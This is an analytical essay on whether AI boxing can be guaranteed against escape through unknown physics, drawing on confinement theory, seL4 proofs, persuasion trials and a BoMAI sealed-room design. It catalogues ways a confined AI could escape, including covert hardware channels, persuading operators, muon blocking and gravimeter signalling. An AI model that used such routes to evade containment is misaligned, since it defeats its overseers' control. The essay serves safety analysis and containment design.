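# Unknown Physics as an Argument Against Guarantees of AI Containment

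## Confining an AI system, and what a guarantee of confinement claims

AI containment, also called boxing or confinement, is the practice of running an AI system on an isolated computer so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its builders have permitted. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) uses the three terms interchangeably. The argument from unknown physics is an objection to the claim that a builder can guarantee that the system has no other way to affect the outside. Builders list possible escape routes based on known physics. If known physics has gaps, the list may have gaps too, and a system that understood nature better than its builders might find a route they had not listed. How far the objection reaches depends on what a guarantee of confinement claims, which is less than the word "guarantee" suggests.

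Developers usually want a box so that they can test an AI system. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people at most cognitive tasks. A prudent team would test such a system before using it, but testing is itself risky if the system has some reason to tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet or persuade its developers to do something dangerous. A box would let the team run the test before knowing the system's goals or capabilities.

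Others hope to use a boxed system by asking it questions, but restrictions that make the system safer also tend to make it less useful. Arbital's *Boxed AI* gives the example of a box that reports only whether certain theorems, fixed in advance, have proofs in set theory. Such a report seems safe to read, but nobody knows how to do anything of great consequence with it. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), wrote that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". A useful box therefore has at least one opening, and its builders have to control what passes through it.

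### The channels a box must close

A channel is any physical route by which something inside the box can affect what is outside it. A carrier is what travels along the channel, such as light, sound, electric current, matter or, in principle, gravitational waves.

The most obvious channel is the permitted output, such as text on a screen that someone reads and acts on. Software faults can open others. The sandbox, the program that separates the AI system from the rest of the machine, may contain a mistake that lets the system reach files or network connections its builders meant to block. The hardware can also leak information. A working computer draws a varying amount of power and gives off heat, sound and radio waves, and any of these can carry a signal. In the university lectures *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov lists power consumption among the mechanisms that can transmit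 information even though nobody intended them to. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that a system with no network connection might still manipulate its own hardware to set up a hidden line of communication.

The people who operate the box are also a channel. The same survey describes trials in which a man of ordinary human intelligence, standing in for the AI, often used argument alone to persuade the gatekeepers to release him. A box with flawless walls can fail this way without any unknown physics. The objection from unknown physics matters for physical emissions, in a box whose other channels have already been dealt with.

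### The confinement problem

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before they worried about AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on private data. The customer wants the answer but does not want the service to pass the data to the service's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He wanted a solution that would hold for any program, so that a confined program might stop working but could not leak the data, however it was written.

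Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. The service may write data into storage that another program can read later. It may hide data in a legitimate output, such as the bill that its owner receives for the work. Or it may use a covert channel, which is one that nobody designed to carry information. His example is the load on a shared computer. The service varies how heavily it uses the machine, and a second program decodes the message from the resulting changes in speed. The signal is noisy, but encodings from information theory can get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero, although a smaller effect makes transmission slower.

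On this account, confining a program requires listing every channel and blocking each one. Lampson thought the number of channels was finite but surprisingly large, and he doubted there would be a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. For the sake of argument, he treated his own six examples as a sufficient list. The worry about an incomplete list is therefore as old as the subject, and it can arise without new physics if a machine is too complicated for its designers to see everything one part can do to another.

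Two other features of Lampson's scheme apply to AI. First, the customer has to trust the supervisor, the part of the operating system that confines programs, because it cannot run under confinement. Second, blocking a covert channel completely may require slowing the program down or generating spurious activity to drown out the signal. A customer who can accept some leakage has a more efficient option, which is to put an upper bound on the channel's capacity, the maximum rate at which it can carry information.

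Confining a program in this sense differs from predicting what it will do. *On Controllability of AI* reports a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. They concluded that the containment problem, as they define it, has no computable solution. *On Controllability of AI* notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. A builder who limits a channel's capacity does not need such a procedure, because the limit is meant to hold whichever program is running. The theorem is still relevant to the permitted output, because limiting a message's length does not rule out harm that nobody can foresee.

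### A guarantee is a conditional

Bounded capacity gives the natural form for a containment guarantee:

*If assumptions A hold, then at most X bits leave the box in time T.*

A bit is the information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Suppose the builders have listed *n* channels, which operate independently, and have shown that channel *i* can carry at most *C*ᵢ bits per second. Then

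*X* = *T* × (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ₙ).

How much information a channel can pass depends on how long it is open. Even a channel limited to a thousandth of a bit per second can pass about 86 bits in a day and 31,500 in a year, which is roughly four kilobytes, or a page or so of text.

A contains two kinds of assumption. Some concern the listed channels, for instance that a given wall weakens radio waves by at least a given factor, and engineers can test these one at a time. The other is that the list is complete, so that there is no channel *n* + 1. If there is one, the true total includes a further term that the calculation omits and provides no way to estimate. The box can therefore leak even if every step from A to X is correct.

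An estimate, unlike a guarantee, is a claim about the actual box. If an engineer puts the chance of a serious leak within a year at one in a thousand, that figure already accounts for her doubts about the assumptions. A guarantee contains no such figure, so someone who thinks the list of channels is probably incomplete can accept it as valid mathematics and still expect the box to leak.

A record of past success is rather weak evidence of confinement. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can reveal bugs in a program but can never show that there are none. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains that testers run a program on a finite selection of its possible inputs for a finite time, and the next run may fail. Lampson noticed an extra difficulty with leaks, which is that they generally leave no sign, whereas a program that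 computes wrongly gives its customer wrong answers. Ten years without a known escape may mean that there was no escape, or that nobody was watching the right channel. If the builders then put a more capable system into the same box, the old record shows only how the box performed against a weaker one.

### Proofs about programs and proofs about machines

The strongest guarantees in computing come from formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that such a proof cannot settle how a running computer will behave. According to Fetzer, deduction can establish facts about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a causal model of that structure, made of physical parts whose behavior deduction alone cannot establish. He concluded that a completely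 reliable method for guaranteeing the performance of programs "is not even a theoretical possibility".

The article angered people in the field. In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten of them (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, since verification researchers did not claim an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer sharpened his point in a printed reply, writing that absolute verification is conclusive but does not apply to causal systems, and that the relative verification that does apply to them is inconclusive. He wrote that he objected to pursuing verification in the false belief that it could guarantee performance.

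The most useful reply came from the logician Jon Barwise in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He agreed with Fetzer that there is a gap between mathematics and machine, but denied that it is unique to computers. Applied mathematicians prove theorems about a model and then apply them to the world on the condition that the model fits. That condition usually can't be proved mathematically, but people still predict orbits and build bridges because they often have good evidence that a model fits. Barwise thought the models of computers were better than average in this respect. He used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for the mistake of forgetting the condition and treating the model as if it were the thing it represents.

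A later exchange shows how easily the condition gets left out. Barwise had quoted a well-known sentence in which C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of program verification, claimed that all the consequences of executing a program can be found from its text by pure deduction. Richard Dudley, a mathematician, wrote in to say that the quotation omitted Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that this phrase was itself ambiguous, because "environment" could mean the computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer is right that no such proof is possible if the word means the physical surroundings, but if it means the description, a proof is possible and its value depends on how accurate the description is.

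Barwise's reply seems correct for ordinary programs, but it offers less assurance about confining an AI system. Consider a logic gate that always produces the right output voltage but also emits a faint radio pulse whenever it switches. The textbook model of a gate describes this device's computation perfectly but omits the pulse, which is what matters for containment. Barwise himself was much less optimistic about modelling a computer's environment and users than about modelling the computer, and he warned that models fail in the situations their builders did not anticipate. An AI system trying to escape would be searching for those situations.

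In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to Fetzer, John McCarthy (1989) made a related distinction using the example of a program that directs aircraft to land. One specification covers which instructions the program issues in response to which inputs, and a mathematical proof can show whether the program meets it. Another specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios and pilots who follow instructions. A proof that the aircraft will land safely must therefore assume a theory of how all those things behave. "At most X bits leave the box" is a specification of the second type, and proving it requires a theory of the box's materials and surroundings.

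### The assumptions behind seL4

The seL4 microkernel is a real case that shows where such a proof stops. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. seL4's developers have machine-checked proofs that its code does what its specification describes and nothing more. According to seL4's account of its proofs, in suitable configurations the kernel also prevents one program from altering another's data, interfering with its access to resources or learning its information without authorisation. The software part of a box has to do very nearly the same things.

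seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which all this holds. The developers assume that about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code (in the version for ARM processors) and some 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. They assume that devices able to write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved. They also assume that the hardware works as their formal model predicts, has not been tampered with, and runs within its operating conditions. For the proof that secrets do not leak, they further assume that the hardware model includes every relevant channel of information, which they acknowledge is false. The proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing. It is still valid, but its conclusion applies only to the channels in the model.

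The proofs are still valuable. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, asked Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, what was left to test in a verified kernel. Klein's answer included code that the proofs assume is correct, unverified configurations, timing, and whether the specification matches what its writers intended. Paulson, a verification researcher, thinks the evidence suggests that bugs do not turn up in the verified code. An explicit list of assumptions also lets a sceptic focus on those instead of having to suspect everything.

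The list of assumptions can also shrink. *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* assumed that the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, was correct. The developers no longer need this assumption on several types of processor, because an automatic tool now checks the translation. They think further proofs could in theory remove every specific item on their present list, but they write that some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to validate those assumptions by means other than proof. Their example is a cosmic ray that strikes the memory and changes a value, after which the theorem no longer describes the machine.

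Cosmic rays are a known hazard, so an engineer can add shielding or error correction against them. Engineers can also protect against heat, radio waves and a fluctuating power supply, but someone had to discover each of these hazards first. A builder who extends the guarantee from the kernel to the whole box must make assumptions about the processor, the walls, the air and the ground, including that nothing else passes between them. The guarantee therefore depends on how well those assumptions are supported.

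## The argument from unknown physics, premise by premise

An earlier version of Wikipedia's article *AI capability control* states the argument from unknown physics in a single sentence. The argument is that if a superintelligence (a system far more intelligent than any person) infers physical laws that people do not know, it may escape by a route they could not have blocked.

Writers on AI risk often mention this possibility only briefly. In the LessWrong wiki entry *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore doubt that a box could hold an artificial general intelligence for long, mainly because the system could persuade someone to release it. They list unknown physics among the "more speculative" ways out, alongside a threat to torture millions of simulated copies of the operator.

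Discussions of physical boxes also include escape routes that need no new physics. According to the think tank IEET's summary of an example in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the system could generate radio waves by moving electrons inside its processors, and a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks such waves, might stop them. IAI's *The AI containment problem* describes a system that uses its processor's cooling fan to send Morse code. An engineer can find both routes with a textbook and then close them. Even so, Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, claimed only that his confinement protocol might delay the harm.

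Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, explained the idea more fully in his pages for Arbital, an online encyclopedia. He began with an example about cooling a house.

### The air conditioner and strong uncontainability

If you asked someone from the tenth century how people in the twentieth might cool a house, they would understand the problem and could offer sensible suggestions, such as building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. They would not suggest an air conditioner, and Yudkowsky argues that they would not recognise one as a solution even if they had the exact blueprint.

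An air conditioner moves heat by changing the pressure of a fluid. At low pressure, the fluid evaporates in an indoor coil and absorbs heat from the room. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the outdoor air, so it releases heat outside and turns back into liquid. Someone who does not know how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a motor, has no reason to expect cold air from these pipes.

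Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses an eleventh-century version of the example to define strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent has this property when it knows facts that we lack and can use them to form strategies that we could not recognise in advance as successful. We can write the condition in symbols. Let *s* be a strategy that would in fact work, *F* the missing facts, and *E*(*s*) how well an observer who has read a full description of *s* expects it to work. The agent is strongly uncontainable for that observer if it has some *s* for which

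*E*(*s*) is low, but *E*(*s* given *F*) is high.

Ordinary unpredictability is a weaker property. Arbital notes that nobody could foresee every move of the chess computer Deep Blue without being able to play at least as well as it did. But Deep Blue's opponents knew all the rules of chess, while the tenth-century observer doesn't know all the relevant rules.

This difference matters for Lampson's worry that a list of channels may be incomplete. A builder who has overlooked the cooling fan will add it to the list once a colleague points it out. But if a channel depends on unknown physics, the colleague could describe the exact sequence of operations that opens it, and she would reasonably dismiss the sequence as harmless. Careful review would not help her much, although an experiment might.

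Strong uncontainability depends on the domain as well as the observer. In tic-tac-toe, the best possible player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Arbital adds that this holds only while the player is confined to the game. A program that could use its transistors as a radio might reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. Every computer game runs on a physical machine, which offers more options than the game itself.

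The property also concerns only knowledge, which the word "uncontainable" tends to obscure. A modern physicist locked in a tenth-century dungeon would know many things her jailer did not, but she might still be unable to escape because nothing in the cell would let her use that knowledge.

### The five premises

Getting from the air conditioner to a leaking box therefore takes several steps. The argument has five premises:

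1. *Dependence.* The guarantee takes its list of possible ways out from current physical theory.
2. *Incompleteness.* That theory is wrong or incomplete somewhere.
3. *Reach.* The matter and energy in the box are enough to produce some effect that the theory misses.
4. *Effect.* The system could use it to achieve something outside the box.
5. *Discovery.* The system could find out how to do this while it is still inside.

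Dependence is hard to dispute. Builders might try to avoid it by measuring what comes out of the box instead of calculating it, but they can only build detectors for carriers they know about. They might also replace the list with a general principle. For example, if they put the box ten light-years away, nothing that happens in it could affect the Earth for ten years, whatever the carrier. This guarantee would be very strong, but it would still rest on a physical theory, relativity.

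The premise that known physics is incomplete is also easy to accept, since physicists have a list of open problems. *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible* adds that Newton's theory of gravity also had extensive support until observations in some conditions disagreed with it. However, the premise is only that a gap exists somewhere. It could concern the interior of black holes or the first moments of the universe, and a computer in a sealed room has no access to either.

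The reach premise holds that the gap in our physics matters inside the box. The box contains ordinary solid matter, a limited supply of power and whatever fields its circuits can produce, so the unknown physics would have to have effects under those conditions. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* gives reason to doubt this, arguing that the laws that constrain people will also constrain a superintelligence and that a more refined physics very likely won't overturn the laws we already know. This is a good reply to anyone who expects the system to cancel gravity, for example, or create energy from nothing. It has less force against an additional phenomenon that is consistent with every known law, although a defender of the argument from unknown physics then has to explain why nobody has noticed it.

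Effect is a separate requirement because a leak can be harmless. Lampson's customer wanted to keep data secret, so for him any transmission to the program's owner was a failure. But for an AI system to influence the world, something outside the box has to respond to its emission, either a receiver that can interpret a signal or matter that the emission changes directly. If nothing responds, the builders' figure for how many bits leave the box may be wrong without causing harm.

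Discovery depends on the system's abilities and evidence, because a usable route out of the box could exist without the system ever finding it. The people who developed air conditioning could handle gases, build apparatus and learn from failures. A confined system may have only its training data and the behavior of its own hardware to work with, and its builders can withhold any description of the hardware. The system could find a procedure that works before it understood why, so the premise does not require a complete new theory.

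The air conditioner, viewed from the tenth century, meets the last four of these conditions. Physical knowledge was incomplete, metal pipes and a suitable fluid could exploit the gap, the result was useful, and people eventually found it. But Yudkowsky chose the example with hindsight. People in the tenth century were equally ignorant of how stars produce their energy, and no workshop of the time could have used that knowledge. His example shows that a gap in physical knowledge can hide a practical device, but not how often this happens. The inventors of air conditioning also didn't have to work in confinement, as a contained AI would.

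### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weak conclusion is that no containment guarantee is unconditional. It follows from the dependence premise and the possibility that current theory is wrong. It doesn't require an actual gap in physics, because nobody could prove today's theories complete even if they were.

This conclusion is sound, but it applies so widely that we learn little about AI from it. It applies equally to a guarantee that a bridge will stand, that a lead case will block a given amount of radiation, or that a box will contain a pocket calculator. People rely on such guarantees every day, and they are usually right to.

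The strong conclusion is that people should not rely on containment for a sufficiently capable system. For this, the possibility of error is not enough, and all five premises have to be likely enough to matter. Dependence holds for any guarantee of the usual form, so we can treat it as certain. Write *I*, *R*, *E* and *D* for incompleteness, reach, effect and discovery. The chance that the system has a usable route of this kind is then

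*P* = *P*(*I*) × *P*(*R* given *I*) × *P*(*E* given *I*, *R*) × *P*(*D* given *I*, *R*, *E*).

Suppose, for illustration, that physics is certainly incomplete and that each of the other three factors is one in ten. The product is one in a thousand. Evidence that physics is incomplete is a good reason to set the first factor at one, but it does not raise the other three.

The argument requires only that some gap be usable, so the calculation can mislead if it describes a single gap. Likewise, refuting one proposed carrier rules out only one candidate. If there were a hundred independent gaps, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of providing a route, the chance that at least one did would be about 10%. Real gaps may be fewer, and they are unlikely to be independent, since the same experiments with ordinary matter limit many of them at once.

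How likely an escape through unknown physics must be before it matters depends on how much harm the escape could do. A risk of one in a thousand may be tolerable when a laboratory tests a system that could do only limited damage, but intolerable when an escape could kill millions of people. It also depends on the other ways the system could get out. If the operators have a one-in-ten chance of letting it out, the builders should worry about them first, because an independent one-in-a-thousand risk from unknown physics raises the total only from 10% to about 10.1%.

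### Yudkowsky's considerations on each side

Yudkowsky sorted the general arguments about strong uncontainability by whether they make a domain look well understood. One argument for uncontainability is that some rich domains are known to be partly unexplored. His main example is human psychology, which is complicated and which people have often found surprising ways to exploit. He also appealed to induction from the past, arguing that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, and that it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

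Some domains, however, appear to be well understood. Chemists have observed the rules of chemistry with great precision and know how they arise from the behavior of molecules. Yudkowsky therefore thinks we can believe that no agent, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. Doing so would require changing the number of protons in the nucleus, but chemical reactions only rearrange the electrons around it. He also takes the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations, as weak evidence against surprises such as faster-than-light travel.

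The lead example shows why it matters whether a claim of impossibility limits the means. A chemist of 1850 who said that no method could change one element into another would have been wrong, because nuclear reactions can. He would have been right to say only that ordinary reagents could not do it, even though he knew nothing about nuclei. A containment guarantee resembles this narrower claim, since it concerns what a specified machine can do with a specified supply of matter and power. But it is also broader than the chemist's claim, because it has to rule out every form of influence on the outside rather than a single outcome.

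On confinement, Yudkowsky asked whether some restriction on inputs and outputs could remove human psychology as a factor and leave the system with a set of options "too small and flat" to contain anything interesting. A flat set is one in which no option achieves much more than the others. He also asked whether present physics can set limits on what machine superintelligences might do a million years from now. His most specific question was whether anyone could reasonably be closer to 20% or 80% confident, under the best conditions, that a sandbox without rich output channels had contained an AI. A rich channel is one that offers many possible messages, such as free text. He left this question open.

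Neither figure comes from a calculation. The question also covers every way a sandbox might fail, including software faults and ordinary radio leaks, so an answer of 20% would not show that unknown physics was the main danger. Even at 80%, there would be a one-in-five chance that the system was never contained. If an escape could be catastrophic, the strong conclusion would follow at either figure. To resist it on Yudkowsky's terms, a builder would need to justify a confidence well above 80%.

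### Persuasion of the operators

The more familiar objection to boxes is that the system could talk its way out. *AI capability control* quotes a 1993 essay in which the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. For every year the prisoner spends planning, the masters do about 32 seconds' worth of thinking. Vinge had little doubt that over some years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

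Trials provide suggestive but limited evidence. According to Bloom and Multicore, Yudkowsky played the AI in five games in which the guard had to listen for at least two hours, while Justin Corwin played 26 with no time limit. Both men persuaded many, but not all, of their guards to open the box. Yudkowsky has not published his transcripts, so others cannot check which arguments worked or whether they would work on a trained operator.

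The two objections are easy to confuse because Yudkowsky later used the air conditioner to support the argument from persuasion. *AGI Ruin* (2022) applies strong uncontainability to unknown psychology instead of unknown physics. The observer in this version comes from the thirteenth century, and Yudkowsky cites optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis as signs of how little we know about brains. He concludes that people should expect to lose to strategies whose success they could not explain even after seeing them. He also concludes that boxing can work only on relatively weak systems because "the human operators are not secure systems".

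The two arguments therefore need different remedies. A builder can weaken the argument from persuasion by removing the guard, cutting the output to a few bits, or letting no one read it, but these steps do not close a physical channel that the builder does not know about. Likewise, a complete and correct theory of fundamental physics would not make a guard harder to persuade.

### The computability result

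The theorem in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) concerns a different problem, although the title sounds like the strong conclusion. The paper defines a machine as containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict that its program will harm people, and allows it to act otherwise. The strategy therefore has to tell harmful runs from harmless ones. A sealed room that lets nothing out would not qualify, because it would also block harmless runs.

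Their proof starts from the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can take any program and any input and determine whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Assume that a procedure called Harm always determines correctly whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and, if that run ends, carries out some harmful act.
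3. Running *T* harms nobody by itself. The new program is therefore harmful exactly when *T* stops.
4. Apply Harm to the new program. Its answer reveals whether *T* stops, and since this works for every *T* and *I*, Harm would solve the halting problem.

No procedure can do that, so Harm cannot exist. To extend this result to containing a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program and can take at least one harmful action.

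The theorem rules out only a method that works for arbitrary programs, so partial methods remain possible, and people already verify restricted classes of software, such as train scheduling software. Alfonseca and colleagues think such restrictions would not help with a superintelligence, because a system that people want to use on epidemics or climate change must run general programs and take in the state of the world. They think the best achievable result is a small but nonzero error rate. However, a cautious operator can choose which kind of error to make by blocking every program she has not proved harmless. The theorem then implies only that she will sometimes block a harmless one.

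No step of the proof depends on what the laws of physics are. The proof treats harm as an operation that a program either reaches or doesn't, and the obstacle is the logic of programs that contain other programs. The proof also assumes that isolation succeeds. Its third step requires that running *T* affects nobody, which Alfonseca and colleagues justify by saying that a Turing machine, the abstract computer of Turing's proof, is isolated from the external world. They also assume that a harm-checking procedure would simulate the program without affecting its surroundings. The argument from unknown physics is that a real computer may not be isolated in this way.

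## A sealed room with its physical assumptions written down

The dependence premise is easier to judge against a particular design. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents an algorithm, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), that works with a human operator in a sealed room. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a score between 0 and 1. The safety argument requires that nothing the two do can affect the outside world until the door opens. An appendix describes the room's design and states the physical assumptions behind it. BoMAI needs far more computation than any real machine could supply, so the room exists only as a design, but its physics can still be checked.

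### The layers of the room

The operator sits in a glass box. A near-vacuum surrounds the glass, followed by a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage around it. Airtight doors lead through each layer. The computer sits in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. He types by blocking laser beams that pass through the glass, and the lasers and their detectors are in the same wall as the computer.

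The operator is locked in the room with the system, and the walls have to hold even if the system has persuaded him to help it. In some other designs, a guard sits outside the box and decides whether to let the system out.

Sensors monitor the pressure in both vacuums. If it rises in either one, the installation erases the computer's memory and blows itself up, with the operator inside. To leave safely, he blocks a particular laser, which ends the session, disarms the explosives, lets air into the vacuums and unlocks the doors. Cohen and colleagues think his job would be much less dangerous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's, and that a nation or a large company could easily afford the room.

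### Three assumptions

The appendix rests on these assumptions:

1. Information can cross space only by matter waves (such as sound), packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
2. The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only his body and clothes, whatever movements he makes.
3. The operator cannot control his body's emission of any massive particles that pass through glass.

Given these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues argue that a builder could stop the operator from sending more than X bits to the outside during a session. This is a conditional containment guarantee, and its first assumption is that the list of carriers is complete. They offer no argument for that assumption. Elsewhere they make the more cautious claim that the room is opaque to all "known" ways that information can travel. The dependence premise is therefore true of this design, as its designers acknowledge.

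Cohen (2019) presented an earlier version of the room in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* on the forum LessWrong, inviting criticism and paying prizes for the best comments. That version listed three carriers: moving matter, light and gravitational waves. The published list covers the same physics but has four carriers because it separates sound from objects and particles.

The second and third assumptions concern only the operator, and the appendix concludes only that the room hides his behavior. But the computer draws more power than a person, switches currents billions of times a second, and has one fewer vacuum between it and the outside. A commenter on the forum raised this problem and asked about the power supply, the cooling and the air. Cohen replied that the power supply would be in the inner concrete wall too, and that the outer vacuum and the Faraday cage would block the computer's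 sound and light. Capping the computer's power would limit how much noise the builders needed to add to hide any signal. He suggested putting an oxygen tank in the room, and perhaps some ice on the floor for cooling.

The ice would be enough to cool a small machine. A 500-watt computer gives off 1.8 million joules in an hour, enough to melt about five kilograms of ice. A rack of AI processors drawing 100 kilowatts would melt about a tonne. A builder would probably have to remove that much heat through a pipe, which would be another path for sound and heat signals. The Faraday cage also needs more thought, because an ordinary one does little to stop the slowly changing magnetic fields that a processor produces whenever its workload varies. An engineer could work on both problems using well-known physics, but the appendix's argument does not cover them.

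### Sound, light and matter

Sound cannot cross a perfect vacuum, but unless the whole apparatus is in orbit, the glass box needs at least one solid support that crosses the vacuum. Cohen and colleagues think the hardest leak to control is vibration through this support and the near-vacuum.

They first narrow the frequencies that matter to a finite band, because very slow vibrations can't carry much information in the time available and the operator doesn't have enough energy to produce very fast ones. The part of the support next to the glass weakens vibrations in this band, and the part next to the concrete adds enough random vibration to drown out whatever remains. This is also meant to cover a few isolated knocks or a precisely measured pulse of heat.

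They suggest weakening the vibrations by detecting a wave at one point in the support and producing an opposite wave farther along, as noise-cancelling headphones do. The cancellation could be perfect in a one-dimensional support, but in a real one the wave varies across the width, so they would alternate the cancelling sections with long, narrow ones that even it out. They call this an interesting engineering problem and do not claim a rigorous solution.

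Information theory shows how such a support would yield a number for X. If the added noise is random in the standard (Gaussian) way, the channel's capacity in bits per second is

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the width of the frequency band in cycles per second, *S* is the signal's power and *N* is the noise power. Suppose that the band is 20,000 cycles per second wide and the surviving signal has a billionth of the power of the noise. Then *C* is about 0.00003 bits per second, or a tenth of a bit in an hour. To use the formula, the builder needs an upper limit on *S*, which she gets from the limited energy in a human body and from measurements of the support.

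The appendix covers light in one sentence, which says that the Faraday cage blocks electromagnetic radiation at the relevant frequencies. The concrete has to block some of this radiation, including visible light and most of the gamma rays that the body's natural potassium emits. Those gamma rays would pass straight through a metal mesh.

For packets of matter, the third assumption rules out a controlled beam of particles that pass through glass. Anything else the operator threw would have to break the glass, which would let air into the vacuum and set off the explosives. However, the explosion would be visible from outside, and the operator could choose when to cause it. If an observer timed it to the nearest second within an hour-long session, it would convey log₂ 3,600, or about 12 bits. A strict value of X would have to include those bits, even though the explosion would kill the operator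 and end the session.

The operator might also signal by moving so that his body blocks some of the particles already passing through the room. Cohen and colleagues identify neutrinos and muons as the only naturally occurring particles that would cross the whole structure. They dismiss neutrinos because a typical person blocks only one every few years, by an estimate from the science writer Randall Munroe. Muons are heavier relatives of the electron, and cosmic-ray collisions in the upper atmosphere send large numbers of them to the ground. Cohen and colleagues propose covering the outer wall with lead to block muons, or accepting the gap on the grounds that nobody will set up muon detectors around the room.

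The lead would have to be very thick, since a muon of average energy at sea level can cross roughly three metres of it and some muons can cross far more. The alternative is to let the signal leave the room and rely on there being nothing outside to receive it, which amounts to denying the effect premise for this one carrier.

### A waving arm

No wall blocks gravitational waves, so the builder can only limit how strongly the operator produces them. Cohen and colleagues judge the waves from his movements far too weak to detect with any known materials. They add that a detector has to be long, but that close to the source the wave weakens with the detector's length faster than the extra length helps. They give no figure for the strength of the waves, but a standard result in general relativity, the quadrupole formula, provides one. For a rod-shaped object turning steadily end over end, the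 power it radiates is

*P* = 32*GI*²*ω*⁶ / 5*c*⁵,

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *c* is the speed of light, *ω* is the rate of turning in radians per second, and *I* is the moment of inertia, which measures how much mass is turning and how far it is from the axis.

Suppose the operator does something more vigorous than waving. He stretches out both arms and whirls them like a propeller, twice a second. If each arm is a uniform rod with a mass of 4 kg and a length of 0.7 m, then *I* is about 1.3 kg m² and *ω* is about 12.6. The formula gives

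*P* ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴⁵ watts.

Using two balanced arms simplifies the calculation, because a single arm would also shake the floor. Even if the floor's motion raised the power a millionfold, the waves would still be undetectable. The LIGO observatory can register waves that change the length of its four-kilometre arms by roughly one part in 10²², at frequencies near 100 cycles per second. Such a wave delivers about 10⁻⁵ watts per square metre. Even if all of the operator's gravitational radiation fell on one square metre, it would be too weak by a factor of about 10⁴⁰. It would also arrive at four cycles per second, where ground vibrations overwhelm LIGO.

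A better detector would be unlikely to help. Most physicists expect gravitational waves to come in quanta, as light does, although nobody has observed one. If they do, each quantum at four cycles per second would carry about 2.6 × 10⁻³³ joules, and the operator would emit one roughly every 70,000 years. The chance of one leaving the room during an hour would then be about one in 600 million.

The operator's ordinary gravitational pull can also carry a message, because it changes when he moves. At close range, this effect is vastly larger than any gravitational wave. If an instrument is buried under the room, five metres below the center of mass of a 70-kg operator, the pull on it changes by about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared when he crouches and lowers his center of mass by half a metre. The best superconducting gravimeters can resolve changes of around 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared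 if they average for long enough, so he could send a slow code through every layer of the room by crouching and standing.

The first assumption covers this only if "gravitational waves" means any change in gravity. On that reading, the claim that nobody could detect the operator's movements appears to be wrong for an instrument this close. In the forum version, Cohen had already proposed a simple remedy, which was to move matter around at random outside the room to hide gravitational signals. Cohen bet that the amount required "really is nothing". That is true of the waves, but to hide the ordinary pull, the builders would need to shift weights comparable to a person. This would be easy, but they would do it only if they had noticed the channel, which follows from a law that dates from 1687.

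### The argument over physical impossibility

Early in the forum discussion, while describing the room, Cohen asked what would happen if information could cross space in some way unknown to physics. He answered that if people ever learned of such a way, they could shut BoMAI down or change the room. Until then, BoMAI might discover one itself, but nobody outside could detect the signals because nobody would know they existed.

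A commenter called the design "pretty thorough from an engineering standpoint" but would not trust it to hold a superintelligence, because of the "unknown unknowns". The commenter pointed out that a channel without a human listener might still move matter or feed into another channel. Cohen accepted this and called his earlier remark hasty. He still thought it unlikely that other forms of transmission were possible, and quite unlikely that an isolated person or computer could produce one.

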